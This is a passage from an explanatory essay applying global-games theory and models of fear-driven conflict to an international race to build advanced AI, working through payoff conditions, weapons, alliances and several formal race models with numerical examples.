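Elimination can start only if the states think θ might lie in a dominance region. If it were common knowledge that θ was between 0.1 and 0.9, no signal would force either choice, and both equilibria would survive at every value. But the regions can be small and remote. Morris and Shin describe a line of players who each care about what their near neighbours do. If θ is below one half everywhere on the line and below 0 along one short stretch, the players on that stretch refuse to invest, their neighbours then refuse too, and eventually nobody on the line invests.

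The theory needs weaker assumptions to predict racing than to predict restraint. Racing is dominant for a government that would race even if its rival were certain to hold back, and most governments can imagine facing a rival that would do this. Restraint is dominant for a government that would hold back even if its rival raced ahead, which is harder to believe if coming second is a disaster. If racing is dominant in some region but restraint is dominant in none, the argument still eliminates restraint below the cutoff, but mutual restraint and mutual racing both remain possible above it.

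A single equilibrium also requires that the states not observe each other too closely. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019) let players receive noisy private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. The usual single outcome holds when the information about actions is poor, but several equilibria return when it is precise. Accurate public signals about θ can also bring back several equilibria.

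Real governments rarely have just two options. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) allows any number of players and actions, such as many possible speeds of development. It shows that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, if choices are strategic complements. But which outcome survives may depend on how the errors are distributed, for example on whether large errors are much rarer than small ones. This can already happen with three non-identical players who have two choices each, or with two identical players who have four each. In one model of a currency crisis with a single large speculator and many small ones, the outcome depends on whose signals are more accurate. The same might well be true of a race between one leading state and several smaller ones.

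Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, finds a more basic limit. Frankel and colleagues assumed that players are unsure of only one number, like θ, while Veiel lets them be unsure of every entry in the payoff table. Two-player games with two choices each still have a single outcome, but games with more choices can lose it because of certain cycles in which the players take turns improving their own payoffs and end up back where they began.

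The mathematics is fairly secure for two states choosing between restraint and racing, but much less secure for several unequal states with a range of options, which is probably the more realistic case.

### Doubts that select restraint

A more serious objection is that Carlsson and van Damme chose one way to relax common knowledge, and other ways lead to different results. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) illustrates this with a story adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

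Let θ be either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability. Only State 1 learns which. If θ is 0.4, State 1's computer automatically sends a message to State 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. State 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in two chance of getting lost, which would end the exchange. Each state sees only how many messages its own computer has sent or received, and each further message adds a layer to what it knows about the other's knowledge.

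If State 2 has received nothing, there is a two in three chance that θ is −0.4, so it races. If State 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, there is a two in three chance that its message never arrived, which would mean State 2 is racing. At θ = 0.4, State 1 can tolerate only a 40 percent chance of that, so it races too. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so both states race even after a thousand messages.

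Suppose we replace −0.4 with 1.2, a value at which restraint is dominant. A state that has received no confirmation then thinks it likely that the other is holding back, and the remaining one in three chance of a race is below 40 percent. Both states therefore hold back after any number of messages. Even if the states have the same thousand layers of knowledge that θ is 0.4 in both versions, they race in the first and hold back in the second.

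A choice is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about the rival that credits the rival with equally defensible choices. In a trust dilemma, restraint and racing are both rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz prove more generally that, for any rationalizable choice, a slight change in the players' beliefs can make it the only one. The new beliefs can match the original ones almost exactly through any number of layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs. An analyst who can observe only a few layers of what governments think about each other therefore can't rule out either outcome. The risk-dominant prediction comes from assuming a particular structure of doubt. Their later paper, *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, extends the result to repeated play, where nearly any pattern of payoffs the players could sustain can become the only prediction.

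This result is strong, but it depends on demanding assumptions. In the version that produces restraint, both states begin by giving a one in two chance to a situation in which restraint is dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the payoffs must be close to the actual ones with high probability from the start, small doubts can again select racing, the risk-dominant choice, but not restraint. They set this case aside because they are interested in situations where the two sides' beliefs have no shared starting point, as often seems true of rival governments. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* criticizes another assumption, that every choice might turn out to be dominant, as unnecessarily demanding in many settings.

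Defenders of global games replied by asking which beliefs lead to a single equilibrium. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, concede that debates about the accuracy of private signals have little basis if nobody can say what the signals are in real life. They propose studying *rank beliefs* instead, which are how likely each player thinks it is that its own view of the situation is more favourable than the other's. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, prove that a single choice survives whenever there is approximate common certainty of these rank beliefs, with or without noisy signals. If the shared rank belief is even odds, the surviving choice is the risk-dominant one.

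In the message story the rank beliefs are lopsided, because each state thinks it has a two in three chance of being one message ahead of the other. The dispute then depends on whether officials think their government values restraint more or less than the rival does, which an interviewer could in principle ask them. If they have no idea, and know that the other side has no idea either, the even-odds rule applies.

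Governments may not be so ignorant of their own rank. Morris and Shin compare a player to a student who knows their own exam score but nobody else's. A student with a very high mark will usually guess that most others did worse. Similarly, a government that finds restraint unusually attractive may suspect that its rival finds it less so. In *Crises* (2016), Morris and Yildiz study players whose signals remain imperfect, and find that rank beliefs are often uneven and that both choices can survive. Rank beliefs even out after a large shock if large shocks are more likely to come from a common cause than from a player's own circumstances. A player hit by such a shock assumes that others have been hit too, but can't tell who has been hit harder. On this account, risk dominance is a better guide to behaviour just after a large shock than in quiet times.

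### How many steps people take

Even if the beliefs are right, the elimination argument can require many rounds of reasoning. With σ at 0.1, it takes 13 rounds to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the cutoff. With σ at 0.01, it takes more than 100. Each round eliminates less when σ is smaller because a state with accurate information has little reason to worry about a rival whose signal is far from its own.

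A government that stops after three rounds of reasoning would conclude that it must race at signals below 0.31 if signals are rough, but only below 0.07 if they are accurate. At a signal of 0.2, better information would therefore leave it free to hold back, although with unlimited reasoning the accuracy of the signals makes no difference. The claim that arbitrarily small doubts are enough to select one equilibrium therefore depends on players being able to follow a very long argument and trusting their rivals to follow it too.

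Morris and Shin argue that the theory does not require "hyper-rationality". A player can reach the same answer by estimating θ, assuming that the rival is equally likely to choose either action, and choosing accordingly. This does not require reasoning about the rival's reasoning, and an official with no special knowledge of a rival might well think this way. However, the fact that this shortcut works does not explain why people would use it, and laboratory tests are needed to find out whether they do.

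The shortcut is least convincing for states that know each other well. A government whose rival has held back for twenty years has some reason to put the chance of a race this year far below one half. The two-state example leaves out such experience because it has no past or future. Morris and Shin treat their solution as a benchmark that players can often improve on through repeated play or other institutions.

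## How fear of being struck second can break a peace both sides prefer

Rival states choose between peace and attack repeatedly, and a state that attacks gives up the peaceful years that might have followed. Chassang and Padro i Miquel add private doubts to a repeated choice of this kind, in work they circulated as a paper in 2008 and published as a journal article in 2010.

This section uses the game from the first section, in which two armed groups collect a benefit π in each period of peace until an attack leaves them with payoffs of F, M or S.

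When the payoffs are common knowledge, peace can last if V is at least as large as F. M and S don't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium each group is certain that the other will hold back and so never expects to receive either.

### When peace survives private doubts

To introduce doubt, Chassang and Padro i Miquel let the benefit of peace vary at random from period to period. Each group sees the current benefit with a small private error before it chooses, and learns the true value afterwards. This creates *strategic risk*, the danger that a rival attacks because it reads the situation differently.

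Each period now resembles the one-shot global game of the previous section, except that mutual peace gives a group today's benefit, x, plus the discounted value of the future. Suppose both groups expect permanent peace from the next period onwards, which is worth δV today. A group whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff gives its rival even odds of attacking. If it chooses peace, it gets x + δV half the time and S the other half. If it attacks, it gets F half the time and M the other half. The two choices are equally good when

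x = F + M − S − δV.

In a normal period the benefit is π, and V = π + δV. The normal benefit is therefore above the cutoff when

**V > F + M − S.**

If this holds, the groups keep the peace in normal periods, so they are right to expect a peaceful future. If V is below F + M − S, even a group that expected permanent peace from tomorrow would attack today. Immediate war is then the only possible outcome when the groups have small private doubts.

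Groups with different payoffs can keep the peace if V is above F for both and

(V₁ − F₁)(V₂ − F₂) > (M₁ − S₁)(M₂ − S₂).

This is the risk-dominance test again, with permanent peace as the reward for mutual restraint.

With Schelling's payoffs of F = 0.5, M = 0 and S = −0.5, peace requires V above 0.5 under common knowledge, but above 1 with private signals. If V is 0.8, both groups attack when signals are private, even though each would rather have lasting peace than a successful surprise attack.

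When signals are accurate, the misunderstanding the players fear, in which one cooperates and the other does not, is very rare. This is because their cutoffs are close together. In the *Supplement to "Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation"* (2010), Chassang proves for a closely related class of games that the two cutoffs differ by less than twice the largest possible signal error. S, the payoff from cooperating alone, still has a large influence on whether peace is possible, although players almost never receive it.

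The condition depends on how small the errors are relative to the variation in the benefit of peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel first let the errors shrink towards zero, and then let the benefit settle at its normal value. If the benefit stopped varying first, both groups would know it, and V would again have to exceed only F. The result therefore suits rivals whose gains from peace change noticeably from year to year and who each follow those changes closely but separately.

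### Why war remains possible

Meeting the condition does not guarantee peace. If a group expects its rival to attack no matter what it sees, it does best to attack too, because M is larger than S. "Always attack" is therefore an equilibrium at every level of noise. Two groups with V = 5 and F + M − S = 1 could still fight.

Private doubts can rule out peace but not war, because attack has a dominance region and peace does not. The benefit of peace can occasionally be so low that a group would attack even a rival that was sure to hold back. But a group that holds back while its rival attacks gets S, however valuable peace would have been, so no signal can make holding back the best response to an attack.

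Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, studies one-shot games in which neither choice is ever dominant. Small errors in the players' private signals then leave three equilibria: both players always cooperate, both always defect, or both switch near the risk-dominant cutoff. The errors determine where players switch if they respond to their signals, but don't ensure that they respond.

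Repeated games can also have more than one outcome, even where both choices have dominance regions. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) shows this for *exit games*, in which two partners decide each period whether to stay together or leave. The value of staying depends on how long each expects the partnership to last, and these expectations can be partly self-fulfilling.

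His thesis gives a numerical example. Leaving is worth 5, a partner who cheats before the split gains 1, and the partner left behind loses 3. The joint project yields 3 per period on average, and the discount factor is 0.7. If the yield has a standard deviation of 1 and both partners know it exactly, the value of the partnership can be as low as 5.3 or as high as 9.9. If each partner instead observes the yield with a small private error, the only possible value is 7.4.

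If the standard deviation of yields is only 0.2, private errors leave two stable equilibria, worth 5.2 and 9.5, with an unstable one between them. The prediction is less definite because a change in the partners' cutoff can decide what happens in nearly every future period. That greatly changes the value of staying. When yields vary a lot, a similar change affects only a few periods, and the supplement proves that enough variation leaves just one equilibrium. By this reasoning, the outcome depends more on expectations in a steady rivalry than in a turbulent one.

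When the yield is common knowledge, the loss a player suffers if their partner abandons them has no effect on the best equilibrium. If players instead observe the yield with private errors, a large enough loss makes immediate exit the only outcome. Fear of this loss can also reverse predictions about who cooperates. In another of Chassang's examples, two people share a project that raises both their incomes, but each can cheat. With common knowledge and standard assumptions about attitudes to risk, wealth makes cooperation harder because the project's income matters less to the rich relative to the gain from cheating. Wealth can make cooperation easier when there are private errors, because being let down hurts the poor most.

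### Guns and nuclear weapons

Chassang and Padro i Miquel wanted to explain why weapons seem to prevent some wars and encourage others. They cite wide agreement that nuclear weapons helped keep the superpowers from fighting each other directly and that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa.

In the model, war becomes worse for everyone when both sides acquire the same additional weapons, so F, M and S all fall. With common knowledge, this always favours peace because a surprise attack becomes less attractive. With private signals, the fall in S works against peace, and the added weapons make peace harder to sustain if S falls by more than F and M combined.

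Suppose deadlier weapons change Schelling's payoffs to F = 0.4, M = −0.2 and S = −0.9. The V needed for peace under common knowledge falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but the V needed with private signals rises from 1 to 1.1. At V = 1.05, groups with private signals could have kept the peace before they acquired the new weapons, but not afterwards.

S can fall faster than the other payoffs because surprise makes an attacker's weapons more effective and a victim's less so. In the benchmark model, two groups fight over a prize, and each group's chance of winning is its share of total effective weapons. Each group also suffers damage that depends on the effective weapons used against it. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and surprise raises the attacker's effective weapons by half and halves the victim's. A group suffers no damage from up to 100 effective weapons and damage of 0.4 from any larger number.

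| Weapons on each side | F | M | S | V needed, common knowledge | V needed, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.35 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

With 60 weapons each, a surprise attack has an effective strength of 90, which is too low to cause the extra damage. With 80 each, a surprise attack has an effective strength of 120, while in an open war each side attacks with only 80. Only the side struck second then suffers the extra damage, so peace is hardest to sustain at this level. With 150 each, an open war is just as damaging as a surprise attack, so a side can't avoid the damage by attacking at the same time as its rival. With 250 each, the victim of a surprise attack can still strike back with the equivalent of 125 weapons, so the attacker suffers the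 extra damage too.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that peace is easiest to sustain when weapons stocks become extremely large, provided that M − S is then as small as it can be. The benchmark model meets this condition if the damage weapons can do has an upper limit. It also assumes that surprise destroys only a fixed share of the victim's strength. If a first strike could disarm the victim completely, the attacker would never suffer retaliation, however many weapons both sides had. A large arsenal therefore stabilizes only if enough of it would survive a first strike, and Wohlstetter worried that too few American bombers would.

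The theory fits both patterns that inspired it, but this is weak support. Whether more weapons help depends on the exact shape of the damage function near the current stock, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel acknowledge that different shapes can fit varied patterns of deterrence. They do not estimate the function for any real weapon. An analyst would need to measure independently how much worse it is to be struck second before using the model to predict the effect of a new weapon.

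### Unequal strength

With common knowledge, inequality in strength can only make peace harder to keep, because the stronger side gains more from a surprise attack and peace depends on the side with the higher F. With private signals, inequality can also reduce both sides' reasons to preempt, because a much stronger group wins whether it moves at once or after its rival, and a much weaker one loses either way.

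Consider an illustrative pair in which the stronger group has F = 0.9, M = 0.8 and S = 0.7, and the weaker has F = −0.2, M = −0.3 and S = −0.35. M − S is 0.1 for the stronger group and 0.05 for the weaker, so the condition for peace is

(V − 0.9)(V + 0.2) > 0.1 × 0.05.

This requires V above about 0.905, only slightly more than the 0.9 needed under common knowledge. The equal pair with Schelling's payoffs needed V above 1. At V = 0.95, then, only the unequal pair can keep the peace, whereas under common knowledge at V = 0.7, only the equal pair can.

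Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that efforts to level the playing field between hostile groups may be misguided, and that "restrained superiority" may be best for peace. Their proof covers a group that becomes overwhelmingly stronger, so it gives little guidance about modest leads. Peace also requires the weaker group to keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. In the example with V at 0.95, the stronger group prefers peace to a surprise attack by only 0.05, and a slightly larger military gain would make it attack even if it did not fear its rival.

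### Peacekeepers, shields and allies

An outside power might promise to stop any war after a delay and impose a settlement. Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that an attacker gains at first but later does worse than it would under the settlement. With common knowledge, this promise makes war more likely because it spares the attacker the later part of the war. Unless the outside power can intervene immediately, it does best to promise to stay out.

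Private signals change this result because a settlement also protects the victim. Suppose a settlement would give each side 1 per year. In some later year of an uninterrupted war, a successful first attacker would get 0.5 and its victim −1.5, while each side would get 0 if they had attacked together. If peacekeepers replace that year of war with a year of settlement, the first attacker's payoff, F, rises by 0.5, but the difference of 1.5 between the payoff from attacking together, M, and the victim's payoff, S, disappears. Before discounting, F + M − S falls by 1, which makes peace easier to sustain.

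If the victim could recover enough to get 0 that year, the same intervention would raise F + M − S by 0.5 and make peace harder. Promised intervention is therefore most useful where the victim of a first strike keeps falling further behind. If victims can recover and retaliate, an intervention that comes late enough mainly protects aggressors. Both sides must also believe the promise, and the model includes no reason for an outside power to keep it.

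Missile defences raise a similar problem. President George W. Bush began deploying a new American system in 2002, and Russia and China jointly condemned it as destabilizing in 2008. The United States argued that a shield only reduces damage from an incoming strike. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, point out that a shield also protects a country from retaliation after its own surprise attack. The shield reduces its owner's fear in the first period of a war, but makes aggression more rewarding in every later period. The more the two sides care about the future, the more likely a one-sided shield is to undermine peace.

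Suppose a player's first-period payoff is 0.5 higher in open war than when surprised. A shield adds 0.1 per period to its owner's payoff in open war and lowers a rival's payoff from a surprise attack by 0.1. If δ is 0.5, the shield helps peace as long as it adds more than 0.12 to its owner's payoff when surprised. If δ is 0.9, it would have to add more than 1.08. At that δ, a shield that added 0.6 would make peace harder to sustain, even though it would remove the owner's preemptive motive by making being surprised no worse than open war.

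An alliance can protect a country more selectively. An ally that joins the war only when its partner has been attacked first raises the partner's S and lowers the rival's F without making the partner's aggression more profitable. Joining such an alliance always makes peace easier to sustain under strategic risk, even if the rival has no ally. But if the ally cannot tell who attacked first, it may help an aggressor, and the alliance then works much like a shield. Chassang and Padro i Miquel see this as a concern in relations between the United States and Taiwan, and note that the 1979 Taiwan Relations Act avoided a collective defence clause.

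### Bargaining and the choice to arm

All these results take F, M and S as given, so they don't explain where those payoffs come from. Baliga and Sjöström instead derive the payoffs from a dispute over territory, in which a challenger claims as much land as its rival would give up rather than fight. If war would be more damaging, the rival will give up more to avoid it, which can encourage both sides to make claims and so make war more likely. They suggest this may explain why there were so many provocations during the Cold War, such as Khrushchev's support for Cuba. Evidence that crises were more common when weapons were deadlier therefore wouldn't show that fear was the cause, since deadlier weapons could also have made both sides bolder in their claims.

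The groups in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model also can't negotiate. Since war destroys value, both sides would usually do better with a settlement if they could trust each other to keep it. In the unequal example, V = 0.9 is too low for peace. But if the weaker group could make payments to the stronger one while peace lasted, worth 0.1 in total, peace would be worth 0.8 to the weaker group and 1 to the stronger. The product of their margins over F would then be 0.1, well above the required 0.005. Payments wouldn't help two equal groups, because they would shrink one margin and raise the other by the same amount, which lowers the product. Equal groups would need some way to reduce the danger of being struck second, such as better warning or forces that are harder to destroy.

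Finally, the groups do not choose their weapons. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies countries that first decide how much to spend on arms, then see each other's forces, then decide whether to fight. If the cost of war is neither very low nor very high, peace can't last forever. Two countries that always matched each other's forces and never fought would each be tempted to save money by arming slightly less, since a small cut would not provoke an attack. In equilibrium, each country's arms vary unpredictably among low levels that invite attack, intermediate levels that deter it, and high levels that allow conquest.

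A better chance of reaching a binding settlement makes peace more likely in this model, but it also makes arms levels more unequal and war more likely when talks are impossible. Jackson and Morelli report that these changes match data on conflicts between 1816 and 2000.

Inequality in arms can keep the peace in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, whereas wars in Jackson and Morelli's model break out between unequally armed countries, because the models differ in what a surprise attack can achieve. Jackson and Morelli's countries see each other's forces before deciding on war, and striking first does not improve their chances of winning. Inequality therefore makes conquest more tempting without reducing any fear of surprise. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, that fear is the main obstacle to peace between equals, and inequality can reduce it. Even where an unequal balance would be peaceful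 once established, two states that both hoped to be the stronger one might still race to get ahead.

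## Which payoffs an AI race has

Fear alone can start an AI race only if the rivals are in a trust dilemma, since in a prisoner's dilemma they would race anyway. Since late 2024, researchers have published several formal models of two rivals, usually the United States and China, competing to build advanced AI. Some cover *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and others cover *superintelligence*, which would far surpass human thinking. The models treat the rivals as playing different games, mainly because they differ on how the risk of catastrophe changes when one side holds back.

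### How a shared risk changes the game

A race is always a prisoner's dilemma if states care only about their relative position. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state falls behind if it alone does more. Each state therefore does less safety work than would be best for everyone. The payoff leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and loss of control is a future one.

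In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include the danger of racing in the payoffs. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. One of them will certainly build AGI first, and a country that races alone is more likely to be first. If either country races, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The two countries share all their information and judge it in the same way.

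Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a restrained country has a 25 percent chance of beating a racing one. If K is the shared cost, the payoffs are:

- V = 6
- F = 8 − K
- M = 6 − K
- S = 4 − K

If K is 1, F is 7 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If K is 3, F is 5 and the game is a trust dilemma. The game switches from one to the other when K equals the expected gain from racing alone, which is 2 here. The RAND report therefore describes both games, despite its title.

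One racer is enough to incur the cost K, so K lowers F, M and S equally, and M − S stays at 2 even if K is 300. No shared cost is therefore large enough to make restraint the best reply to a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues leave private information to future work. If each country had small private doubts about K, the even-odds rule for restraint would require V − F to exceed M − S, so K would have to exceed 4 rather than 2. Even then, mutual racing would remain possible, as in the surprise-attack model, because restraint has no dominance region.

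They also consider a longer race, in which each country commits to a pace and collects ordinary returns on its AI investments until AGI arrives. With K at 1, a country gains 1 in the final contest by racing against a restrained rival. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint can still hold as long as the slower pace earns at least 0.11 more per round. If the chance is 50 percent, the slower pace has to earn at least 1 more. But interim returns can also favour racing. With K at 3, the final contest favours restraint by 1, but an extra 0.2 per round from racing would outweigh this while AGI is still distant. A state might then race for the revenue, even if it thought the final prize was not worth the risk.

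A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the risk of losing control above which the race becomes a trust dilemma. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone either wins or, if it fails to control the system, dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected value when the risk exceeds 10 percent, so that is the threshold. It doesn't depend on how bad losing to a rival would be.

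The loser's payoff is irrelevant under common knowledge, but it matters when each side has private doubts about the risk. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. Under that assumption, with small private doubts, the two sides would race at any risk below about 18 percent. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 25 percent.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an AI race is a trust dilemma, using the premises of people who want to race. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, losing control of the system would threaten its owner's survival, and the few people in control of it could take over their own country. These dangers all lower F, the payoff from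 racing alone. If together they lower it enough, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does.

The paper's illustrative payoffs are V = 10, F = 2, M = 1 and S = 0. The tipping point is then eight ninths, so a state would hold back even if it thought its rival was 85 percent likely to race. This is the basis for the paper's claim that an agreement could survive even if verification were far from perfect.

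In a second, much less reassuring example from the same paper, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese control as no better than extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent, which would take very good verification. The example leaves out the risk of war and the danger to democracy. Including them would raise this threshold, so how good the verification has to be depends on how large those dangers are.

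### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger of a catastrophe, however large, will not stop a race if both sides would suffer it equally. He compares the payoff of the first side to deploy AGI with that of the side left behind.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the side that deploys it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If it isn't, each side loses 200.

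| Loss to each side in a catastrophe | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 |
| 2,000 | −750 | −800 | 50 |

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both columns, so it cancels out when one column is subtracted from the other. A side that expects its rival to deploy does better to deploy first, even though it expects a net loss from doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from about 17 to 150. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000, the upper end rises to 1,350, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region.

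The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only half of the payoff table. In the notation used here, Tan's comparison is closest to M − S, because the side that waits faces a rival that deploys. The RAND model has the same cancellation in the same place. Tan's comparison leaves out V, the payoff when neither side deploys an unsafe system. If the rival holds back, a side that also holds back avoids creating a risk, so the harm from a catastrophe counts in full.

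This also explains Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons. In his nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, and a more destructive war makes attack less attractive. In his AI race, a state that waits sees its rival deploy. The cases differ because he assumes that the rival is restrained in the first and racing in the second. Tan says that his model applies once a race is under way, when the rival's acceleration can be taken for granted, and that the RAND model applies before it begins. If so, the two results are compatible, because a large shared danger can keep two states from starting a race without making either of them stop alone once it has begun.

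Even against a racing rival, the cancellation requires that waiting leave the risk unchanged. More generally, for a state facing a racer,

M − S equals what racing gains in the contest, minus the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk between both sides racing and only the rival racing.

If catastrophe is equally likely whether a side races or holds back against a racing rival, the harm it would do doesn't affect that side's choice. If holding back lowers the risk by even one percentage point, a large enough harm makes restraint the best reply to racing. Holding back could lower the risk because the careful side might still finish first, its absence might take some pressure off the rival, or two unsafe systems might be more dangerous than one. In Tan's own model, the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on research, but he compares the two sides' payoffs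 at a single moment, so he doesn't count the benefit of a delay that would give both sides more time.

The difference in risk can also favour racing. If a state believes that its own system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60 percent chance, it sees racing as a way to reduce the danger. This belief adds 20 to the advantage of deploying first when the loss is 200, and 200 when the loss is 2,000, so such a state races harder the more it fears catastrophe. Tan calls this added advantage a "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. Both sides may well believe that their own system is the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

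### Rivals that can slow down and watch each other

The models so far treat racing as a single choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

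A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If safety advances at a speed g and the top speed is 1, racing adds 1 − g to a company's speed. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster that racing brings, averaged in a way that allows for the danger growing as the race goes on:

| Rate of disaster from racing | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
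|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The two limits differ because a company loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too. If it slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both slow down, each avoids the harm from its rival's extra progress, so it loses only (1 − g)(α − β).

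In the middle region, the companies are in something like a trust dilemma, because both prefer pacing but each does best by racing if its rival always races. The gain from racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a slight lead over such a rival earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

In the high-risk region, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never will. The risk of disaster depends on whichever company is further ahead, so the leader can keep both within safe limits until the rival catches up. The cancellation fails here because the leader lowers the risk by waiting. It would still hold for a company level with its rival or behind it, since that company's pause would not slow the frontier.

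In the low-risk region, both companies earn more when both race than when both pace, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Each company can respond immediately when the other speeds up, which removes most of the gain from moving first. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide new systems until they deploy them.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. The companies count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and they would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else. But when danger rises in proportion to the lead over safety, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

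### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − A, so the loser gets nothing if A is 1 and as much as the winner if A is 0. A catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racer wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is no such risk.

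They find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust the states face the trust dilemma, where either both pause or both race. In Subversion the leading state pauses and the trailing one races.

Subversion can arise when one state has a large lead. Suppose that A is 1, C is 2, and the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If racing triples a state's odds of winning, the trailing state can raise its chance from 20 to 43 percent by racing while the leader pauses. Its payoff is then 0.24, compared with 0.20 if both pause. The leader still does better by pausing, which gives it 0.44, than by racing too, which gives it 0.38, because it already has a good chance of winning and a lot to lose from a catastrophe.

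### Adding private doubts

Roussel and colleagues treat C as known and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. The calculation below uses their formulas but is not in their paper. It lets each state form its own slightly inaccurate estimate of C.

If the two states are equal, each has a 50 percent chance of winning when they make the same choice. Racing alone triples a state's odds, which raises its chance of winning to 75 percent. If a state that raced wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, as before.

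| Payoff | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − A) | 1 − 0.5A |
| F | 0.75 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.25 × (1 − A) | 0.8875 − 0.25A − 0.1125C |
| M | 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.5 × [0.85(1 − A) − 0.15C] | 0.85 − 0.425A − 0.15C |
| S | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × [0.85(1 − A) − 0.15C] | 0.8875 − 0.6375A − 0.1125C |

The number multiplying C in each payoff is the chance of catastrophe, which is 15 percent if both states race, 11.25 percent if one does, and zero if neither does. A state that pauses while its rival races lowers the risk by only 3.75 percentage points, because it still has a one in four chance of winning safely. The cost of catastrophe therefore does not fully cancel when the state compares racing with pausing.

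Three comparisons give the boundaries:

- Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if V is at least F, which requires **C ≥ 2.22A − 1**.
- Restraint is best even against a racer if S is at least M, which requires **C ≥ 5.67A − 1**.
- With small private doubts, the cutoff is where V + S equals F + M, or **C = 3.08A − 1**.

If the winner takes everything, so that A is 1, the three values are 1.22, 4.67 and 2.08. The payoffs at four values of C show how the game changes:

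| C | V | F | M | S | Game | With small private doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Trust dilemma | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.09 | Trust dilemma | Both hold back |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.31 | Restraint always best | Both hold back |

When C is between 1.22 and 2.08, fear alone causes the race. At C = 1.5, each state gets 0.20 when both race but would get 0.50 if both held back, and neither would gain by racing if its rival held back.

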